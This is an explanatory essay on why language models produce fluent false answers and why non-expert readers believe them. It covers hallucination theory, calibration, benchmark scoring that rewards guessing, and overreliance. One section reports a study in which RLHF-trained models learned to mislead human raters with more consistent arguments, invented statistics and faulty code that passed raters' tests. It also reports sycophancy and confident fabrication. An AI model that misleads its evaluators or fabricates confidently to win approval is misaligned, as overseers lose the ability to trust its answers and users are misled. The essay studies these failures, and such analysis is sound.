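# Fluent errors by language models: why they mislead people who cannot check them, and whether they are "bullshit"

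## The problem and the basic terms

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are language models further trained to answer users. Their answers are nearly always grammatical and well organised, but some are false, and the false ones usually read just like the true ones. A reader who knows the subject may catch the mistake, but other readers have little to go on except the prose. Some philosophers argue that such text is "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

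In October 2023 the philosopher Sarah Fisher asked ChatGPT, "Could you describe the time when John Major fell in a pond?" She reports the exchange in *Large Language Models and Their Big Bullshit Potential* (2024). Major was Britain's prime minister from 1990 to 1997, and Fisher knew of no such fall. ChatGPT replied with five paragraphs, which said that in the summer of 1992 Major was shaking hands at "a local event or garden party" in the countryside when he stepped too close to the water and fell in. According to the reply, photographers caught the moment, Major came out soaked and smiling, the public warmed to him, and he joked about the fall in later interviews. When Fisher entered the same question again in November 2023, ChatGPT replied that no such incident was documented and that she might be misremembering.

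A reader who knows nothing of British politics could have noticed little wrong with the October reply. Major was prime minister in the summer of 1992, so the detail that is easiest to look up was correct. A suspicious reader might have noticed that the story has no village, day or newspaper, and that the pond was "likely obscured by foliage", which is an odd guess about something that photographers watched. But people often retell old news this vaguely.

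Someone who followed British news in the 1990s can test the story far better by using what they know from outside the text. A prime minister who fell into a pond in front of the press would have been on every front page, so this reader would expect to have heard of it. Because they haven't, they have reason to doubt the story. A newcomer to British politics can't use this test, because they wouldn't expect to have heard of the incident even if it had happened.

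The November reply would not have helped the newcomer either, since it is as fluent as the first and worded about as confidently. Fisher at first thought that ChatGPT had begun to check its output for truth between the two conversations, but she retracts this in a footnote because other users could still get false accounts from the same or similar prompts. So even a reader who spotted the error at once could not tell from the text what had produced it.

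Models have improved on such questions since 2023, though very unevenly. Arena, a site that compares language models, presents a test by Peter Gostev called BullshitBench. Its 100 questions use real terminology from software, finance, law, medicine or physics, but none of them makes sense. Across 88 model configurations up to early 2026, the share of replies that clearly rejected the question ran from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the top score, and OpenAI's best result was 48%. Three language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the replies and agreed with one another only about 80% of the time. Small gaps between models therefore mean little, but grading noise does not explain a range from 2% to 91%.

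The phrasing of a question also affects whether a model challenges a false assumption in it. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned each of roughly 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five prompts, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with citations. In December 2025 they ran these prompts on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The models left 26–42% of the false assumptions unchallenged overall, and 37–70% when the prompt was most insistent. The models tested included GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the leading models of late 2026 may well do better.

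Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false statements in two forms, alone and inside a routine work request that discouraged extra comment. The models corrected the statements 80–99% of the time when they appeared alone, but only 10–80% of the time inside the work request. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 96.3% to 10.0%. The instruction against extra comment presumably explains part of the drop, and a user who gives it has in a sense asked for silence. But a user who does not know that the statement is false cannot tell that the instruction may suppress a correction they need.

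### How the text comes about

Fisher outlines how a language model works with a few toy examples. During training, the model processes a vast quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and gives each word a position defined by hundreds or thousands of coordinates. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which can be parts of words or whole phrases.) "Dog" and "cat" might share a coordinate that tracks being alive and differ on one that tracks the noise an animal makes, so that "dogs bark" is likely and "cats bark" is unlikely. Given the opening "The dog barks at the", the model computes the probabilities of possible next words, and "cat" and "postman" both get high ones. It picks one of the likely words with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next word. A five-paragraph answer takes several hundred rounds.

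In this basic form, no step of the loop looks anything up, so the story of the pond did not come from a database. Nor, as far as anyone knows (Fisher's qualification), does any step compare the sentence with the world. The loop often produces true sentences because they are common in the training text. For example, "The capital of France is Paris" has appeared there far more often than the same sentence with Berlin. When the training text has little or nothing on a subject, the loop still returns a probable next word, because there always is one. After a request to describe the time when something happened, a description is very likely to follow.

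A program with this training alone makes a poor assistant. It may follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further, classically by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns from these choices to predict how a person would rate a new answer. The language model then generates many answers, the second model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. The language model still produces text by predicting the next word, but it is now more likely to produce the kinds of text people liked.

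People often prefer true answers, but not always. A rater who had never heard of John Major could easily have preferred the October reply, which is livelier and does what the question asked. Chen and colleagues note that earlier research linked RLHF to sycophancy, the tendency to give answers that please the user at the expense of accuracy.

### Hallucination, calibration and overreliance

Engineers call a falsehood that a model presents as fact a *hallucination*. Some researchers dislike the word because it suggests a mind that sees things, but the technical use does not require such a mind. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, treating hallucination as a separate kind of error from poor logical reasoning and the repetition of common human misconceptions. A reader who cannot check an answer cannot tell these errors apart. The broader term *fluent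 error* covers any false or unsupported statement, whatever its cause, in well-formed, plausible prose that shows no sign of being wrong.

Anyone counting hallucinations has to decide how to treat questions that a model declines to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that evaluates models, reports two figures from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual recall. The index adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and stays the same when the model declines. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. Suppose one model gets 60 out of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, while a second gets 45 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 45. The first model is more accurate, but its hallucination rate is 100%, compared with 18% for the second, and its index is 20, compared with 35.

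In November 2025 the best models scored only slightly above zero on this index, which means that on a difficult set of questions they were right barely more often than wrong. Scores have since risen considerably. On a newer table from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but an index of only 46. The difference implies that it gave wrong answers to about 22 of every 100 questions, when abstaining would not have lowered its score.

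Users could tolerate errors if doubtful answers came with a warning. That requires *calibration*, a match between confidence and how often the answers are right. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on seven in ten such days. A language model's confidence may be a number that engineers compute from its word probabilities, a percentage stated in the answer, or the answer's tone. A standard measure groups answers by confidence, takes the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that is always 100% confident but right 60% of the time is off by 40 percentage points.

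Something close to that occurs in practice. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audits a small model that runs on the user's own device. On factual questions, the model's confidence stayed near 100% almost regardless of accuracy. On 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about a nonexistent entity, it invented an answer 69.1% of the time. It refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, which rules out blanket caution, and the audit attributes the inventions to a failure to recognise questions that should not be answered. This model is a bad case, since the rates for the comparable small models in the audit were more than 40 percentage points lower. People can be badly calibrated in the same sense, as when a reader feels sure of every answer that sounds sure.

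*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines *overreliance* as accepting or following incorrect AI recommendations. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add that overreliance is a behaviour, as distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. A person can therefore overrely on a chatbot without trusting it, as when someone who thinks poorly of chatbots copies out the pond story because they need a quiz question by tonight.

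People who are able to check a model's answers can also rely on them too much. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who filed a court brief with six nonexistent cases that a language model had generated. The lawyers knew how to look up a case but did not do it. A *novice*, by contrast, is a user who knows too little about the field to judge an answer by its content. If the answer comes without sources, the novice faces what *Large Language Models as Search Engines* calls a "source barrier" and can only trust the model. Sources help, but the model may misrepresent them.

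*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimates how often a model gives a confident wrong answer and a person relies on it. It multiplies the rate at which the model gives wrong answers in wording that signals certainty by the rate at which people rely on such wording. For GPT-4o the product averaged nearly 10% across languages, and for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B it reached 40%. Both models date from 2024, so the figures are dated. This calculation is valid only if people rely on confident wrong answers as readily as on confident right ones, which is a reasonable assumption about people who cannot check the answers but a poor one about experts.

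### Two separate questions

Why do people who cannot check such text believe it, and is "bullshit" a correct description of it? These questions are independent, but they tend to come up together because once someone asks the first about the pond story, the answer to the second seems to be yes.

A text can mislead readers regardless of what produced it. If a conscientious encyclopedist had taken the pond story from a hoax and printed it in good faith, she would not have been indifferent to truth, but her readers would be as wrong as ChatGPT's. Fisher accepts that the same is true of machines. On her account, a model that checked its output against an outside source would no longer be bullshitting, even if the source was bad and the model therefore kept producing falsehoods.

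A statement made with indifference to truth can still be true. The linguistics blog Language Log quotes Frankfurt's remark that bullshit "need not be false" in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post about the 2024 paper in which Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply the word to ChatGPT. If unchecked next-word prediction is bullshitting, then the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" is also bullshit when it is produced that way, even though no reader is worse off for believing it.

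The two questions also need different evidence. Researchers can find out why people believe fluent errors by showing answers to readers, some of whom know the subject, and seeing which ones they accept. Whether the errors are bullshit depends on how the model produces them and on whether indifference requires a mind that could have cared. Proof that a model keeps some internal track of what is true would matter a lot to the second question, but it would not have helped the newcomer reading about John Major's garden party.

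## How language models come to state falsehoods fluently and confidently

The loop that wrote the pond story always returns a next word, but that does not explain why models make some kinds of error much more often than others. They almost never misspell a word, yet they often invent birthdays, book titles and incidents. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday as a day and month, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

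Every reply gave a date in the requested format, but all of the dates were wrong. They also differed from one another, which is good evidence that the model had no reliable date to give. But someone who asks only once sees one date, stated plainly, and can't tell that a second attempt would have produced a different one.

### What a model can learn from text

Language models state some falsehoods, such as popular misconceptions, because people have written them so often in the training text. But Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that errors would arise even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their proof concerns *pretraining*, the first stage of training, before RLHF.

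The proof can't cover every possible model, because some models never err. A program that always outputs "I don't know" states no falsehoods, and neither does one that only recites true training documents. But both are bad at matching the probabilities of text in general, including text outside the training set, which is the purpose of pretraining. The proof therefore applies to models that match these probabilities reasonably well.

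Its main idea is to compare writing with an easier task. Imagine a quiz in which half of the statements are true ones of the kind found in the training text, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The task is to label each statement as valid or not. A language model can serve as a quiz-taker without any further training: engineers take the probability that the model gives to a statement, and count it as "valid" if the probability exceeds one divided by the number of possible falsehoods. The model's error rate as a writer then has a minimum that depends on its error rate in the quiz:

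error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in the quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. For most facts there are far more ways to be wrong than right, so the fraction is small. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of real text above it. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down.

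If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a model that has learned how birthdays work but nothing about this person gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date, including the right one, falls just below it, so the model labels them all as false. That is correct for the false half of the quiz and incorrect for the true half, so its quiz error rate is 1/2. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%. A model that picks dates this way is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

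A model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones on some subject can't write only true ones about it, unless it declines to write about it at all. Kalai and colleagues say their result holds for any method of fitting a model to the distribution of text, whether or not the model writes one word at a time. People sometimes blame false statements on word-by-word writing, because after "Adam Kalai was born on" a model has to produce some date. Kalai and colleagues reply that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

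Facts that a model has no way to learn are hard to count directly because they are missing from the training text. The paper estimates how common they are from the facts that appear only once, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. For example, if a fifth of the birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species she has seen only once, then roughly a fifth of the birds she sees next will belong to species that are not in the notebook yet. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many similar facts the text never mentions, though the facts that appear once need not be the ones the model gets wrong.

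The exact theorem subtracts a correction for sampling noise, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This lowers the minimum error rate by about 12 percentage points with a million examples, but by only half a point with a billion. The theorem also shows that some learning method exists whose error rate is hardly higher than the share of single mentions. So in this simplified setting, the unseen facts account for nearly all the errors that a well-calibrated model has to make.

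Style is much easier to learn than a fact that rarely appears in the training text. A 300-word obituary gives a model about 300 examples of how English words follow one another, but perhaps only one mention of the person's date of birth. Other obituaries teach the model more about English and how obituaries sound, but nothing about that person's birthday. After millions of documents, the model has seen nearly every sentence reinforce grammar, spelling and tone, while the birthday may still have appeared only once. Facts that recur are also easy to learn, and models rarely get the capital of a country wrong. This is a problem for readers who don't know the subject, because the prose is just as good where the model lacks knowledge.

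Older language models were bad at both fluency and factual accuracy. Trigram models, which dominated in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. Anyone who reads English can spot the mistake if it produces "his mind". Most of the errors that remain in modern models take outside knowledge to spot.

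Single mentions do not explain every error. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the argument published in *Nature*, discusses invented references. Books and articles appear on web pages, on CVs and in other works' reference lists, so few should appear only once in the training text, yet models are notorious for inventing references. The paper's explanation is that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. This is plausible and consistent with the theorem, which only sets a minimum error rate, but it means that models can get a fact wrong even when it is common in the training text.

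Language models can also make mistakes when counting letters. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten trials. This simple question is hard for the model because it receives the word as chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out first and correctly counted one D.

The theory is also only loosely tied to truth. It builds on an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework counts anything in the distribution of documents as a fact. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 paper does separate valid statements from errors, but it assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. Real training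 text contains hoaxes and mistakes, so the paper predicts that real error rates will be higher than the minimum it derives.

Even so, a finished product need not hallucinate. A program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and output "I don't know" to everything else. It would predict text terribly, with a large δ, but it would not hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Developers train models further after pretraining, often to reduce such errors, which leaves the question of why the models still guess.

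### Why scoring favours a guess

Kalai and colleagues blame the way models are tested. Developers compare models mainly on benchmarks that give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer. A model that is 30% sure of an answer scores an average of 0.3 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing still scores higher on average when the model is only 5% or 1% sure. Abstaining therefore never helps, just as a student loses nothing by answering every question on a multiple-choice exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

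A penalty for wrong answers changes the sum. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the model that is 30% sure can expect 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points from a guess, so it should abstain. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. The break-even point is 75%. In general, to make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds some target t, the penalty has to be t/(1 − t). (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

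"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that the model has the same information as a student who has read the exam rules. It also proposes doing this in the well-known benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence when a dozen others reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine score answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

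Benchmark scores do not train a model by themselves, but developers use them to help choose their data, their algorithms and the model they release, so habits that lower scores tend to disappear. This is a believable account of how companies work, but it does not show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from benchmarks and how much from other parts of training.

The *Nature* version does show that the incentive exists. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose o4-mini, even though it is the worse source of information.

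Kalai and colleagues also tested a remedy on four leading models of 2025. The model answers each question twice and checks whether the answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't. This would probably have caught the three birthdays. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the share of wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, while the share of correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. With OpenAI's GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% and correct ones from 49% to 42%. Most users would presumably prefer this, since GPT-5 avoided about four wrong answers for every correct one it lost. But the remedy would lower both models' scores on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers.

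When the researchers added the scoring rule to each question, the remedy improved the score of all four models at every penalty they tried. The improvement at a penalty of zero is less surprising, because there the remedy was a different procedure that picked the better of two answers and never abstained. The experiment compared ready-made systems, so it shows which version a developer would choose under each rule, but nobody has yet trained a leading model under the new rules to see how it behaves.

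The results with penalties of 3 or 9 points are less encouraging for the proposal. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero, even though the questions stated the score for abstaining. A program that answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. Telling a model the penalty for an error helps only if its estimate of its own reliability is roughly right.

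Abstaining also deprives users of some correct answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions when they came without instructions. When it was told that only correct answers counted and that it should make its best guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it could perhaps have answered a quarter of the declined questions correctly. Those extra guesses are useful to someone who can check them, but someone who can't has no way to tell each correct answer from the three wrong ones that come with it.

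### What training on human approval adds

Many developers also train models on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kalai and colleagues cite work in which RLHF made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But it can also weaken the link between a model's internal probabilities and its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, an earlier model, showing that it was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

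A more direct worry is that human raters reward answers that look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used about 150 hours of human evaluation to compare models before and after RLHF on two tasks, with 250 questions for each.

The first task was reading comprehension. The model received a question about a long story and two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the story, but it was about 5,000 tokens long and would take most people around 15 minutes to read. So although they were good readers, they knew little about the story when they had to decide.

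In the second task, which was programming, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem correctly. They could write their own tests and run the program. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgments.

After RLHF, raters approved the models' output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three setups, while the models got hardly any better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that raters judged correct rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the reading task, from 46.7% to 70.2% with one built from general chatbot preferences, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programming. The researchers calculated these rates only on questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions the models failed cannot explain the rise.

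The raters worked just as hard on the trained model's output. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). But the output itself had changed. Before RLHF, a model might begin by defending answer A and end by defending answer B, which exposed the error. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more relevant. One rater accepted a wrong answer because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had made up the statistics. The faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed every test that a rater wrote, whereas earlier ones had typically failed the first.

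Serious problems in the training setup weaken this as evidence that ordinary RLHF produces more convincing falsehoods. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for the reading task and found that it cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Relying on GPT-4o's judgment, they estimated that this left out the information needed to answer the question in 86–88% of cases. The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but no part of the story.

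Under these conditions the model could not learn to be right, and the reward model could not have rewarded it for being right, so it could only learn to sound convincing. In Chandna and colleagues' own runs of the original code, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%, which is chance. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell while the reward rose, so the original result also seems to depend on the older model or its prompts.

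The critique reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. It objects less strongly to the programming task, where the study's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The false acceptance rates therefore still stand as measurements of how raters judged these particular models, but the critique casts doubt on whether normal RLHF would have produced such models.

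The study is therefore a warning about commercial products, but its figures cannot be applied to them, because it used models with 7 billion parameters, which are small even by the standards of 2024, and companies combine human preferences with many other kinds of training. Chandna and colleagues do accept the general point. They write that optimising for approval has misled people in real products, although the feedback there came from users rather than hired raters.

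The faulty setup is still informative about people who can't check answers. A reward model without access to the story is in much the same position, since it can judge an argument only by how it sounds. Training against that reward model produced better arguments for wrong answers. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the language model for actual correctness, and it misled raters far less often. So the danger is probably greatest where raters know too little to tell a good answer from one that only looks good. Those are also the cases where the eventual users most need raters to tell the difference.

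### How often models err in 2026

Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate counts only the questions that a model did not get right. It is easy to confuse with the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly.

The table gives both for seven models. The SimpleQA rows are calculated from the scores that Kalai and colleagues report for unmodified models without a stated penalty. The AA-Omniscience rows are derived from figures that Artificial Analysis published in April 2026 for GPT-5.5, and from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the test, for the other two models. All values are approximate.

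| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Wrong, among questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | SimpleQA | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | SimpleQA | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | SimpleQA | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SimpleQA | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | AA-Omniscience | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
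| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave wrong answers to nearly the same share of questions, even though Gemini answered almost twice as many correctly. This is because Gemini hardly ever declined to answer, while Claude declined a third of the time. Among the newest models, Claude Fable 5.1 gives over four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon.

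A user who can't check an answer might care most about a third number, which is how often the model is wrong when it gives an answer. This is about one in four for Claude Fable 5.1 and about one in fourteen for Gemini 4 Carbon. Both tests consist of hard questions, so errors should be rarer in everyday use. But the gap between the two models is large, and users may not be able to detect it from the wording of a single answer.

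Models now decline to answer much more often. When Artificial Analysis launched its test in November 2025, the lowest hallucination rate among the models it covered was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. In October 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. The comparison is rough because the newer version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy. The scores do not seem to depend on memorisation of the published questions, since the average difference between scores on public and private questions was only 0.2 points across 86 models.

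A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself make a model useful, because a model can reach one by declining to answer nearly everything it doesn't know, however little it knows. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters. Gemini 4 Argon is a milder case. Its net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) was outside the top three, which implies that it answered no more than about half of the questions correctly.

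Companies also publish their own hallucination rates. The Next Web (2026) reports that the rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These rates are lower than those in the last column of the table, but the two sets are comparable only if they count the same thing. For the same model, the rates per claim, per answer and per unknown question can differ severalfold.

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience mainly test what a model can recall. With web search, a model may find a page containing a fact that appeared only once, or never, in its training text. It then has to copy the fact correctly instead of reconstructing it. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, so an error rate measured on recall alone will often be too high for a chatbot that looks things up.

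Search helps less with errors that don't come from a missing fact, such as miscounting the letters in a word. It also can't answer questions whose answers aren't online, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it. If a search finds nothing, the model must again either guess or admit ignorance, and right-or-wrong scoring still favours guessing. A search for John Major falling in a pond, for example, should find nothing. Whether the model then denies that it happened or invents five paragraphs about a garden party depends on how developers have trained it to handle an empty result.

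## How readers judge an answer they cannot check

A reader who asks about John Major and the pond sees only the reply, not how the model produced it. They can test its content by comparing its claims with what they already know or with a source they look up. Or they can judge it by signs, which are features that seem to indicate a good answer and that a person can spot without knowing the subject, such as fluent prose, a confident tone, length, detail, references and apparent reasoning.

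Someone who followed British news in the 1990s can test the content of the pond story, while a newcomer has to judge it by outward signs. The same person may do either, depending on the subject. Gaba, Wall and colleagues interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025). Most could assess its accuracy on subjects they knew, and others relied on outside checks. But looking something up also takes some knowledge of the subject, because the reader has to choose a reliable source and understand it. A newcomer who searches for the pond and finds nothing may not know whether a small incident from 1992 would be online at all.

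Readers accept fluent errors for different reasons. Some, like the newcomer, cannot check the story. Others could check but don't, like the lawyers who filed a brief with six nonexistent cases. Still others check and get it wrong. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could test the code they rated, but they still approved almost half of the faulty programs from the model trained on human approval.

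People who check an answer badly can also reject a correct one. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), participants judged claims with various kinds of help. ChatGPT correctly rejected a claim about a music room for prisoners in Alcatraz, but one participant overruled it because of a memory from a tour of the prison. Another participant read Wikipedia passages about the Bee Gees, found only a couple of tours mentioned, and still accepted the false claim that the band had toured eleven times.

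The remedy depends on the kind of failure. The lawyers needed a reason to open a database of cases, whereas a newcomer to the law might open it and still misread what a case decided. But signs can mislead both, since people who can check an answer may decide whether to bother based on how good it looks.

### What a weak check is worth

A check protects a reader only if it leads them to treat right and wrong answers differently. Let a be the model's accuracy, H the share of its right answers that the user accepts, and F the share of its wrong answers that the user accepts. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

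(1 − a)F / ((1 − a)F + aH)

The numerator counts the wrong answers that the user accepts, and the denominator adds the right ones.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and an expert and a novice both accept 95% of its right answers. The expert accepts 30% of its wrong answers and the novice accepts 90%. These figures and those in the table below are invented. The table gives the results per 1,000 answers and repeats the calculation for a model that is right 98% of the time.

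| Model's accuracy | User | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Expert | 855 | 30 | 45 | 70 | 3.4% |
| 90% | Novice | 855 | 90 | 45 | 10 | 9.5% |
| 98% | Expert | 931 | 6 | 49 | 14 | 0.6% |
| 98% | Novice | 931 | 18 | 49 | 2 | 1.9% |

With the less accurate model, 9.5% of the answers the novice accepts are wrong, compared with 10% for someone who accepts everything, so the novice's checking barely helps. With the better model, errors become rarer for both users, but the novice still catches only 2 of the 20 errors, while the expert catches 14.

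The example assumes that F stays the same as models improve. But F could rise if the remaining errors are the hardest to notice, or if people check less carefully because they rarely find errors.

The table also shows that, with the better model, the novice rejects 49 right answers to catch 2 wrong ones. This novice would do better to accept every answer, unless accepting an error is about 25 times as bad as rejecting a right answer. The expert rejects only 3.5 right answers for each error caught.

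The formula is easier to interpret as odds. Among the answers that a user accepts, the odds that one is wrong are

(1 − a)/a × F/H

The first factor depends only on the model and the second only on the user. If F equals H, the second factor is 1, and the user's judgment has no effect on the share of errors. So general distrust of chatbots doesn't help by itself. A user who grows more suspicious of every answer, and so halves both F and H, accepts fewer answers, but the same share of them are wrong. To lower that share, the user needs some way to tell wrong answers from right ones.

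### Judging a model as one would judge an expert

Laypeople had to decide which experts to trust long before chatbots existed. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a fake one. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) studies a case in which a novice hears two experts contradict each other and must decide which is more credible. The novice either has no opinions about the field or isn't confident enough in them to use them.

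Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* for people who cannot find out whether it is true, and *exoteric* for people who can. Much of an expert's argument is esoteric for a novice, so the novice can seldom gain what Goldman calls direct justification, which requires being justified in believing the premises and seeing that they support the conclusion. But the novice may still gain indirect justification. If one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes, and he never rebuts hers, the novice has some reason to think that she knows more, even if the novice cannot assess any of the rebuttals.

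Goldman asks how to choose between experts, and considers their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, and their credentials, interests, biases and track records. A chatbot user usually has one source, which is right most of the time, and needs to know which of its answers are wrong. Evidence about the source helps the user estimate a, the model's accuracy, but it lowers F/H only if it also helps the user tell right answers from wrong ones.

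Goldman allows that an expert's quick, smooth reply may be a sign that she already knew her opponent's points and had thought about them. But he warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can achieve the same polish without the knowledge. He also cites Scott Brewer's point that demeanor is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as in the days of the sophists. Training on human approval creates something like this market, because it rewards whatever raters like in an answer. And since a chatbot replies quickly and smoothly to nearly every question, readers cannot use its smoothness to judge any particular reply.

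**Credentials.** Goldman thinks of credentials as a kind of agreement, since established experts certify trainees who have mastered the field's methods and basic facts. Models can also pass exams. But a person who passes a medical exam very probably has ordinary abilities the exam does not test, such as counting the letters in a word, and a model may not. An exam result is therefore weaker evidence about a model's other abilities than about a person's.

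**Interests.** Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who compared published reports on new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This is one of the more accessible kinds of evidence, because a novice can often find out who paid for a study. Checking for interests would not have helped with the pond story, because nobody stood to gain from a claim that John Major fell into a pond in 1992. Developers have an interest in pleasing users, but knowing this gives a user a reason to doubt pleasing answers in general and little help in picking out the false ones.

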